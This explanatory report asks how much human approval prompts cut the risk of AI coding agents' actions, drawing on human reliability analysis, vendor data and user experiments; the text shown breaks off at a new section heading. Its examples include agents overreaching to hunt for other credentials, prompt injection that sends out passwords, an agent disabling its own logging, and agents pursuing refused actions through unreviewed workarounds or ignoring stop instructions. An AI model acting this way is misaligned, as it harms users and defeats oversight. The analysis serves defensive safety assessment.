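# How much a human approval step reduces the risk of AI agent actions

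## What an approval step is and how analysts treat a human check

An approval step pauses an AI agent until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. An agent here means an AI system that carries out a task by using software tools, for example to read files, run commands, send messages or make payments. Each request to a tool is a tool call. The person who allows or refuses the call is the reviewer, who in most products is also the user who set the task.

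Many risk assessments lower an agent's estimated risk because of this pause. Some reduction seems fair, since a person who sees a harmful command can stop it, but the size of the reduction is harder to determine. Some harmful commands never reach a person, and people approve some of those that do. Engineers in weapons plants, and later in nuclear power stations, faced a similar problem with operators and second checkers, and from the 1950s onwards they developed ways to quantify it.

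### From proposal to execution

For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic describes a case from its incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code project. The agent listed the remote branches, which sit on a server that colleagues may share, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches, which sit on the user's own machine.

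Suppose that command must pass an approval step. The language model inside the agent can only write the command as text. The program around the model receives this text as a tool call and checks it against stored rules. If a deny rule matches, the program blocks the command, and if an allow rule matches, it runs the command without asking. If neither applies, the program holds the command and shows it to the user, who can allow it, allow it and stop being asked about similar commands, or refuse. If the user approves, the program runs the command, which deletes the branches from the server, and returns the output to the model, which plans its next step. If the user refuses, the program doesn't run the command and sends the refusal to the model, which may propose something else.

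The approval prompt shows a command, but any harm comes from the command's effects. A command can delete old branches by matching a pattern instead of naming them, so the reviewer has to work out which branches will be deleted and whether the original request covered them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about decisions of this kind. The answers depended on the scope and risk of the action, its fit with the task, familiarity with the agent, and the environment in which it was running. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and were less sure what the agents did out of view.

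### The usual arrangements

Few products ask for approval before every action. In Claude Code's manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files in its working directories freely, but the program prompts before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where the agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data directories without a prompt. Writes anywhere else in the user's home directory always need approval, because they could alter the agent's own permission settings. Submitting a workflow also always needs approval, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

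OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. By default, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to go beyond it. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Only the other 720, about 7 per cent, would have interrupted a user for approval in manual mode.

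Users then reduce the number of prompts with standing allow rules, which approve a whole class of commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command outright. Another 43 per cent had rules for interpreters, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". These rules are nearly as permissive, since a Python script can do almost anything the user can do. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had the same Python rule. One configuration file gave standing permission to launch a second copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

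In another arrangement, the agent explores the project, writes a plan and waits for the user to approve or reject it before editing anything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with plans, though a user may reject a plan because it is a poor design, so the gap does not measure how well they spot danger. The agent also writes the plan before the commands exist, so the user in the branch example might have approved "remove old branches" as one line of a sensible plan.

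An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, lets file reads and edits inside the project through unreviewed and checks most other actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no, with a bias towards blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so that prose cannot sway it towards a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user. In the OpenAI snapshot, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 boundary-crossing actions. After the 7 denials, the agent found another way forward in 4 cases and stopped for the user in 3.

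A user can also switch off the prompts for all but a few commands, such as those that delete critical directories. Anthropic's documentation recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, but a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in it, by the company's count in August 2026.

### Defaults in late 2026

Human approval was the common default in early 2026. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production systems as of April and found approval prompts in 15. They also reported that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. Claude and Codex prompted the user by default, and ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every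 action under a permission policy. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny its actions.

In August, Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and on 22 October it extended the change to most Claude apps on those plans. The company justified the change partly by citing an experiment in which paid testers allowed most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Wang and colleagues' observation therefore no longer applies to one of the largest vendors, but it still fits much of the field. The user is the default reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, according to the company's documentation, and *PegasusAI Studio*, from November, keeps human approval for its riskier actions. Agents outside software work also tend to run for only short stretches without human intervention. *Dependable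 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 68 per cent of 86 deployed systems, across 26 fields, ran at most ten steps before someone intervened.

A setting's name is weak evidence that a person must approve an action. Michael and Roesner observed the Claude chatbot, while set to "Needs approval", create an email draft without showing an approval prompt. A tag in the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval.

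### Why an agent proposes a dangerous action

A dangerous action is a tool call that would cause harm the user did not authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might attempt one.

The agent may exceed its instructions while working towards the user's goal. One agent in the company's log hit a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job.

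An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster. That job could have belonged to someone else.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's stored passwords and keys to a web address "for validation", and an agent that treats the text as an order will send them.

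Finally, the agent may pursue aims of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice at that time. A hypothetical example is an agent that disables the logging of its own actions to continue with something the user never requested.

The cause of a harmful action affects what evidence a reviewer has. Overreach looks like reasonable problem-solving taken a step too far, and a reviewer can detect it only by comparing the action with the user's request. An upload of passwords to an unknown address looks wrong even without that comparison. An agent with hidden aims could word its request to seem harmless, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that this could fool their automated reviewer. In synthetic tests, that reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of injected ones in three attack categories. Human reviewers may show a different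 pattern, but results for one cause are a poor guide to the others.

### Human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis is the engineering practice of estimating how often people fail at defined tasks. It began in the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems and then in the manufacture and handling of nuclear weapons, according to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009). People assembled these weapons by hand, so a reliability figure that covered only the parts left out human error. Alan Swain of Sandia presented a method for predicting error rates at a symposium in 1962 and followed it with the monograph *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963). His group spent the decade collecting data on human performance, mainly for weapons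 assembly.

According to *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012), the method entered nuclear power through a reactor safety study in 1975. After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, Swain and a co-author revised the method and published it as a handbook in 1983, and it became central to US plant safety assessment. The regulator had good reason to want it, since a 1985 study cited by Kelly and Boring attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the risk at nuclear plants to human error.

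These models break an accident into a chain of events, each of which either succeeds or fails. Engineers can usually calculate a pump or valve's chance of failure from what they know of the equipment. For an operator's action, analysts use the human error probability, which is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. A value of 0.01 means one expected failure in a hundred attempts. The probability applies to a task under stated conditions, and time pressure or a badly laid-out control panel can raise it. Boring stresses that analysts treat error as a product of circumstances more than of personal shortcomings.

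A worked example from Kelly and Boring's course shows how much a second chance can reduce the risk of failure. A crew must isolate a reactor's coolant system from a heat-removal system. They fail if they do not restore signal power (probability 0.01), do not restore control power (0.01), or close neither of two valves. The probability of failing to close the valve is 0.01 for valve 1 and 0.5 for valve 2, so the probability of closing neither is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Adding the probabilities of the three failures, an approximation that works for small numbers, gives a total of 0.025. Without the second valve the total would be 0.03, so the extra valve halves the risk of failing at the valve step but reduces the total risk by only a sixth.

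Analysts include human checks in the same calculation. The course classes a second checker as a recovery action, which corrects an earlier failure before it does harm, alongside alarms and automatic safety systems. Like every other event in the model, a recovery action has its own failure branch. An approval step fits this pattern well, with the agent's dangerous proposal as the earlier failure and the reviewer's check as the recovery action. If an agent proposes a dangerous action in 1 task out of 1,000, every such action reaches a reviewer, and the reviewer allows 40 per cent of them, then a dangerous action runs in about 4 tasks out of 10,000. The 40 per cent has to be the chance that the reviewer misses the error given that this agent has already gone wrong, which may be higher than the reviewer's miss rate on easier errors.

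The method has long been limited by a lack of data on how people behave in serious accidents, which are rare. Analysts have filled the gaps with expert judgement and results from other settings. Boring defends this practice as plausible and useful, but acknowledges that it applies findings outside the context that produced them. Applying a control-room error rate to a developer reviewing an AI agent's shell command moves even further from that context.

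### Catches, misses and false refusals

A reviewer can make a mistake by allowing a dangerous action or by refusing a safe one that the user wanted. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 prompts.

| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 12 (catches) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Safe and wanted | 28 (false refusals) | 952 | 980 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer refuses, here 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. The miss rate is the remaining 40 per cent. The false refusal rate is the share of safe and wanted actions that the reviewer refuses, here 28 out of 980, or 2.9 per cent. Vendors use other names for these rates. OpenAI's "recall" is a catch rate. Anthropic's "false-negative rate" is a miss rate, and its "false positive rate" is a false refusal rate.

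Product logs usually contain only the figures in the bottom row. This reviewer approved 96 per cent of requests. A second reviewer who also refused 40 requests, but only 2 of the dangerous ones, would have the same approval rate and catch just 10 per cent of the dangerous actions. A perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of requests. Anthropic put the approval rate for Claude Code prompts at 93 per cent in March 2026 and 97 per cent in August, and took the later figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from the approval rate alone, because most of the requests were probably safe.

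A catch rate also means little without the rate of false refusals. A reviewer who refused all 1,000 requests would catch every dangerous action but make the agent useless. Automated reviewers face the same trade-off. The second stage of Anthropic's automated reviewer cut false refusals from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but misses on a small set of real overreaching actions rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

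Real logs also contain refusals that fit neither row of the table. A developer may turn down a harmless command because the agent has taken the wrong approach, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems record these refusals separately from rejections of a single action. Analysts who count them as catches will overstate the protection, while counting them as false refusals will make the reviewer look too obstructive.

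## Defining the credit and counting what reaches the reviewer

The credit due to an approval step is the harm it prevents. This depends on more than the reviewer's catch rate, because some dangerous actions run without review, and some harm still happens another way after a reviewer refuses an action.

### Expected harm with and without the step

Suppose an assessor lists the kinds of dangerous action an agent might propose in a year. Each kind has an expected number of occurrences, *n*, and an average harm, *h*, perhaps in money or hours of repair work. Without an approval step, the expected harm is the sum of *n* × *h* over the list.

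With the step, a dangerous action still does its harm unless it reaches a reviewer before it runs (probability *r*), the reviewer then refuses it (*c*), and the refusal keeps the same harm from happening some other way (*s*). The step removes a fraction *r* × *c* × *s* of the expected harm from that kind of action. The credit is the harm removed, divided by the harm without the step:

credit = sum of (*n* × *h* × *r* × *c* × *s*) ÷ sum of (*n* × *h*)

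An assessor can write the same figure as a product:

credit = coverage × catch rate × stopping rate

Coverage is the share of expected harm from actions that reach a reviewer in time. The catch rate is the share of that harm from actions the reviewer refuses. The stopping rate is the share of harm from refused actions that the refusal prevents. The credit is the product of the three, so coverage of 0.8, a catch rate of 0.6 and a stopping rate of 0.9 give a credit of 0.43.

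The product is exact only if each action is weighted by its harm. Experiments usually report a catch rate that counts every dangerous action equally, and using that rate can make the product badly wrong unless reviewers catch severe and minor actions equally often. For example, an agent might propose nine file overwrites that would each take an hour to reverse and one password leak that would take 91 hours to fix. A reviewer who refuses all nine overwrites but allows the leak catches 90 per cent of the actions and 9 per cent of the harm.

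The weights also affect the catch rate in real data. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a scripted agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused about 60 per cent of these. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. If an assessor counts that call as harmless and excludes it, the catch rate rises to 68 per cent.

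The risk reduction factor, 1/(1 − credit), gives the number by which the step divides the expected harm.

| Credit | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.43 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

An assessor who divides the risk by ten because "a person approves every action" is claiming a credit of 0.9, which requires coverage, catch rate and stopping rate to each be at least 0.9. If all three are equal, each has to be about 0.965.

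### Naming the alternative

The credit for an approval step is one minus the ratio of expected harm with the step to expected harm under an alternative, so changing the alternative can change the credit's sign. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic used to justify its new default, people refused 143 dangerous commands, an automated reviewer blocked 937 from the same set, and people refused 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. If every command is equally harmful, every command reaches a reviewer and every refusal holds, those counts give three different credits for a person's approval, depending on the alternative.

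| Arrangement | Alternative | Commands that run (arrangement / alternative) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | No check | 910 / 1,053 | 0.14 |
| Person | Automated reviewer | 910 / 116 | −6.8 |
| Person and automated reviewer | Automated reviewer | 110 / 116 | 0.05 |

A credit of −6.8 means that replacing the automated reviewer with a person would let through almost eight times as many dangerous commands. The last row assumes that people would refuse the same 6 commands if they saw only those the automated reviewer had allowed, but the experiment did not test this.

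Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it doesn't establish a credit, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other, the ratio for all sessions could be quite different.

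In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve or reject every action blocked 60 per cent of the overreach, while people who saw only the actions a model passed on blocked 54 per cent. The model passed on all seven overreaching actions, so both groups saw them all. With only 34 and 44 people in the groups, the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, asking for approval of every action has a credit of 0.12 over the mixed arrangement, but requires 18 prompts instead of 10.

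### Why the approval rate doesn't help

The approval rates in product logs put almost no limit on the catch rate. If a reviewer refuses 300 of 10,000 prompts, the approval rate is 97 per cent, the same as Anthropic's August figure for Claude Code. If 10 of those prompts were for dangerous actions, the refusals may include all 10 or none, so the catch rate can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The false refusal rate is nearly the same in both cases, at 2.9 per cent if the reviewer caught all 10 (290 of 9,990 safe actions) and 3.0 per cent if the reviewer caught none (300 of 9,990).

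The number of refusals limits the catch rate only when there are more dangerous actions than refusals. If 600 of 10,000 requests were dangerous and the reviewer refused 300, the reviewer caught at most half of the dangerous ones. But few people would keep using an agent if 6 per cent of its requests were dangerous.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. When Claude Code's approval rate rose, refusals fell from 700 per 10,000 prompts to 300, perhaps because reviewers became careless or because the agent made fewer poor suggestions. Either number of refusals could include all 10 dangerous actions. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which prompts were dangerous.

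### How much of the harm reaches a reviewer

Coverage depends first on which actions the software holds for approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Coverage was zero because her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no software blocked the deletions until she approved them. Coverage was also zero in the version of ChatGPT's agent mode that Michael and Roesner examined.

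Even in programs that hold actions for approval, users' settings let many actions run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code users had an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some time used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

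Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode, which gives the most direct limit on the credit. If those sessions skip the prompts and all sessions are equally risky, coverage can't exceed 0.75, and the credit can't exceed 0.75 times the catch rate. A perfect reviewer would then reduce the risk by a factor of at most 4. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions would earn a credit of at most 0.45, which reduces the risk by a factor of 1.8. Better wording in the prompts can't raise the 0.75 limit on coverage, because nobody sees a prompt in the bypass sessions. If more than a tenth of the expected harm comes from sessions without prompts, the approval step can't reduce the risk by a factor of ten.

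The ceiling is approximate because users can change modes during a session and a few commands still require approval in bypass mode. The assumption that prompted and unprompted sessions are equally risky matters more. If an unprompted session carries *k* times the expected harm of a prompted one, coverage is at most 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25*k*). This ceiling rises to 0.90 if *k* is one third and falls to 0.50 if *k* is 3.

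Users may turn off prompts mainly where an agent can do little damage, as Anthropic advises. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Complex tasks give an agent more steps and more chances to go wrong, though they are not necessarily more harmful.

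The limit on coverage also falls as users gain experience. In the same data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40 per cent. If risk is equal across sessions, this lowers the limit from 0.8 to 0.6. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for newer users, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring. Interruption can limit a slow harm, such as a long series of deletions, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a password. An assessor who counts interruption should therefore credit it separately.

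Allow rules are harder to convert into a coverage figure. A Python rule doesn't match an ordinary deletion command, so the user would still see a prompt for it, but the same deletion inside a Python script would run without one. Suppose the broad rules, which 48 per cent of users had, let through half of the harm for those users, and these users are spread evenly among the sessions with prompts. Coverage within those sessions is then 1 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.76, and overall coverage is 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.57. The half is invented, but the example shows how quickly separate exemptions reduce coverage. Anthropic's automated mode suspends such broad rules while it runs. A product that relies on human approval could do the same, but its users would see many more prompts.

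Averages over all tool calls are a poor substitute for this work. In a sample of 998,481 calls from Anthropic's public interface for developers, 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The irreversible calls may account for most of the expected harm, but these averages don't show how many of them had a human in the loop, which could be anywhere from none to all. "In the loop in some way" also includes much looser arrangements than a prompt before each action.

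### What the damage reports add

Public reports of damage help show where coverage fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub's public issue pages. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a flaw without a demonstrated effect. The researchers excluded cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

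Failures in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for them to judge the action. Six reports fall into both groups. Automatic approval mostly reduces coverage, because nobody looks at the action. When the prompt is uninformative, someone looks but can't see the danger, which reduces the catch rate. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

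Failures in the software's guardrails contributed to 147 reports. In 77 of these, the agent used a shell command that fell outside the rules for its built-in tools. For instance, the software might block the agent from reading a file with the file-reading tool but let it print the same file from the shell. In 52 reports, counted with some overlap, filters checked the text of a command but failed to detect its effect. Many products use such filters to decide which commands need a person's approval, so a faulty filter can let a command run without anyone approving it.

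How much an approval step reduces risk also depends on which actions trigger a prompt. The coding agents Codex, Cursor and OpenCode can all write freely within the project. Among the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues could classify, 42 per cent involved harm outside the project. An approval step that applies only when an agent acts outside the project could not have stopped most of the rest.

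These reports can't supply a catch rate or a credit, because people don't file a report when they refuse a deletion and nothing happens. They are more useful for weighting actions by severity. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40 per cent of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, 29 per cent took substantial effort to reverse and 31 per cent were easy to reverse. People probably report dramatic losses more readily than small ones, so everyday damage may be milder. Even so, an assessor should give a lost archive more weight than an overwritten file that one command can restore.

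An experiment can count both the actions that reach people and those that don't. Yan asked one group of 35 people to set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Of the 245 overreaching actions the group faced, the rules allowed 15 to run unseen, blocked 31 and sent 199 to the users, who refused 66. Users therefore saw 81 per cent of the overreaching actions (human coverage) and refused 33 per cent of those they saw (the catch rate), so they stopped 27 per cent of the total. The rules and users together stopped 40 per cent.

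Users in this group approved 133 overreaching actions, almost nine times as many as ran unseen, so coverage was not the main problem. If they had refused as often as the people who were asked to approve every action, the arrangement would have stopped about 61 per cent of overreaching actions. Part of the low catch rate may come from selection, since people who chose "never" for private information would probably have refused those requests anyway, and the rule took those refusals out of the count. But approval was also higher for the airport call. All 31 people who saw a prompt for it allowed it.

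### What happens after a refusal

A refusal stops one tool call, but the agent may still pursue the same result. For example, a reviewer who refuses the command to delete the old branches might next see a script called "tidy repository" that deletes them. If the reviewer misses 20 per cent of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently, the chance of approving at least one of three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent.

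In the credit formula, the catch rate on the first attempt is still 0.8. The stopping rate is the chance that the next two attempts also fail, 0.8² = 0.64. With full coverage, the credit falls from 0.8 to 0.51 and the risk reduction factor from 5 to about 2. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt gets through.

| Attempts | Miss rate 0.05 | Miss rate 0.2 | Miss rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
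| 1 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 78% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer who has just rejected a request to delete the branches will probably recognise the same deletion a minute later. If the reviewer always repeats the first judgement, further attempts add nothing and the chance stays at 20 per cent. It could also exceed 49 per cent if the effect is harder to see in each new version or the reviewer gives in to repeated requests.

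Another attempt may not reach a reviewer at all. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks the usual deletion command leaves several other ways to delete, including one inside Python. A person's refusal has the same weakness if the user has a standing rule that allows Python, because the agent can then carry out the refused deletion without a prompt. A broad allow rule can therefore lower both the coverage and the stopping rate.

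There is little evidence on how often agents do this. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent didn't go on to cause the refused harm after any of the 7 denials, but with so few cases, that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 35 per cent. OpenAI also monitors for agents that try to game the reviewer, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

Codex limits the number of attempts. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the automated reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround, and it ends the agent's turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews. An agent can still make three attempts, which at a miss rate of 0.2 would give it the 49 per cent chance of an approval calculated above. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so an agent that mixed harmless requests with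 harmful ones could continue until it reached the limit of ten. Ten harmful attempts would have an 89 per cent chance of at least one approval if the attempts are independent.

Telling the agent to stop works only if the agent obeys. In 56 of the 290 damage reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. Sometimes it ignored the instruction, and sometimes the instruction was lost from its working memory when the program condensed a long session. The stopping rate would depend much less on whether the agent obeys if a user could rule out a whole approach and the program enforced that refusal, for example by blocking every change to the remote branches for the rest of the session. This would still not prevent harm caused by a combination of permitted steps, where there may be no single call to refuse.

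### Whether prompts encourage riskier delegation

The formula compares harm on a fixed set of tasks, but an approval step may change which tasks people give to agents. A developer who expects a prompt before anything serious happens might let an agent work on a production database she would otherwise have kept from it. A company might issue broader credentials for the same reason. Injury researchers call this risk compensation. Hedlund says in a lecture that people "use up" the added safety through riskier actions.

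If the step multiplies the risk of the delegated work by *g*, the net credit is 1 − *g* × (1 − credit), which is negative when *g* is larger than the risk reduction factor. A step with a credit of 0.45 would do net harm only if the delegated work became more than 82 per cent riskier. For a step with a credit of 0.1, an increase of just over 11 per cent would be enough. The objection is therefore much more serious for weak approval steps.

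Road safety has the longest record of such effects. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) gives a formula in which the actual change in safety equals (1 + *f*) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour. When *f* is 0, a safety measure works as expected; at −1 it achieves nothing, and below −1 it makes safety worse.

For laws that required seat belts, the chapter puts *f* between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers gave back little or none of the benefit. Anti-lock brakes did less well. One analyst predicted that they would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes in Germany, but when researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without them, total crashes hardly differed. The crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, which suggests some benefit, but less than predicted.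 Painted pedestrian crossings had the worst result. Relative to the number of people crossing, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians at marked crossings as at unmarked ones. The chapter attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

Later research outside driving also gives mixed results. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* describes one study that found cycle helmets had no effect on speed and another that found men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection. It seems to be uncommon for riskier behavior to cancel all of a measure's protection, though the painted crossings show that it can happen.

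An approval prompt may make people feel protected whether or not it works. Yan's participants reported feeling highly in control in all three arrangements, although one blocked 40 per cent of the overreach and another 60 per cent. Their tasks were fixed, so the experiment couldn't show whether feeling in control would lead them to delegate more.

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) did measure delegation in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, where 300 participants played firms setting prices against a competitor. One group set prices without an algorithm, another could hand over all pricing for a round of the game, and a third could take an algorithm's suggestions and override them. People adopted the algorithm significantly more often when they could override it, and adoption ranged from 45 to 86 per cent across the groups and rounds. This supports the first half of the objection,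 that a veto makes people more willing to delegate. The experiment provides less evidence for the second half, because it measured how often people used the algorithm in a pricing game, not how dangerous a task they would give it.

Similarly, 55.1 per cent of software practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrained risky actions. That may be a sensible response to a real reduction in risk, and it becomes a problem only if people overestimate the safeguards.

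Prompts can also discourage delegation, because answering them takes time. Anthropic reports that on team and enterprise plans, users of its automated mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes than others, though they may have been more productive already. If prompts do reduce delegation, they will reduce total harm partly by reducing output, and the credit will look larger when measured per month than per task.

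None of these studies measures what matters most here, which is how much riskier the tasks people delegate are when they know the agent will ask first. A trial could measure this by randomly assigning users the same agent with or without approval prompts, then comparing the files, accounts and credentials each group lets it use. Until then, an assessor can calculate the credit for a fixed set of tasks and state how large an increase in delegated risk would cancel it.

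## Experiments on people approving agent actions

Experiments that measure a catch rate directly are the best place for an assessor to start. In these, people could allow or refuse an agent's actions, and the researchers knew which actions were dangerous. Few such experiments exist. In two from August 2026, people refused 14 per cent and 60 per cent of the dangerous actions, which would give risk reduction factors of 1.16 and 2.5 with perfect coverage and a perfect stopping rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds 960 decisions by 80 volunteers, mainly to compare four prompt designs. Other studies measured something close to a catch rate, such as whether programmers found a fault in an agent's finished code, and they help explain why the two refusal rates differ so much.

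### Refusing a clearly dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command was only text on the screen, so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent.

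The sample is large, and the decisions are independent because each tester saw only one dangerous command. If sampling error were the only uncertainty, the true rate for testers like these would be between about 12 and 16 per cent. The larger uncertainty is how closely the test resembles real work.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The long run of prompts may have dulled their attention. Alternatively, the late group may have contained more careless reviewers from the start, because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether each tester saw the command at a random point. An assessor can use 5 per cent as an average for long sessions under either explanation, but needs to know which one is right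 to predict whether shorter sessions would raise the catch rate.

The most obvious objection is that the testers had nothing to lose. A developer whose own work is at risk has more reason to read a deletion command than a tester whose project disappears when the study ends. Some testers may have understood the command and allowed it because they thought a test environment held nothing worth protecting. That would be normal behaviour, given how the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues treat isolated environments.

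The true catch rate on real projects could therefore be higher, but only a much higher rate would change the assessment. If developers refused dangerous commands in their own code three times as often as the testers did, the catch rate would be 41 per cent and the risk reduction factor at most 1.7. To justify a factor of ten, they would have to refuse at least 6.6 times as often as the testers did.

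Other features of the experiment probably made the commands easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have read more carefully than they normally would. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and since each one replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, it probably had little to do with the agent's current work. Real overreach tends to be related to the task, like the command to delete remote branches after a request to clean up old ones. People might catch fewer than 14 per cent of commands like that.

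Anthropic also had an interest in people scoring low, because a low score supported its change of default. It's reassuring that Anthropic used an outside vendor and published raw counts, but the article doesn't include the commands or the testers' instructions. It's also unclear who the testers were, since they are "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart.

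A more serious gap is that we don't know how often the testers refused safe prompts. If they refused 3 per cent of them, which is roughly how often Claude Code users refuse any prompt, then they refused dangerous commands over four times as often as safe ones, and some of them were clearly reading the prompts. If they refused 10 per cent of safe prompts, most of the 143 refusals could be luck, and the testers would have almost no ability to recognise danger.

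Some of these objections imply a catch rate above 14 per cent and others imply a lower one, but none is strong enough to imply a high rate. The result applies best to people approving a stream of technical commands in someone else's project. It is a weaker guide to rare decisions that the reviewer knows are important. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

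### Refusing actions that go beyond the task

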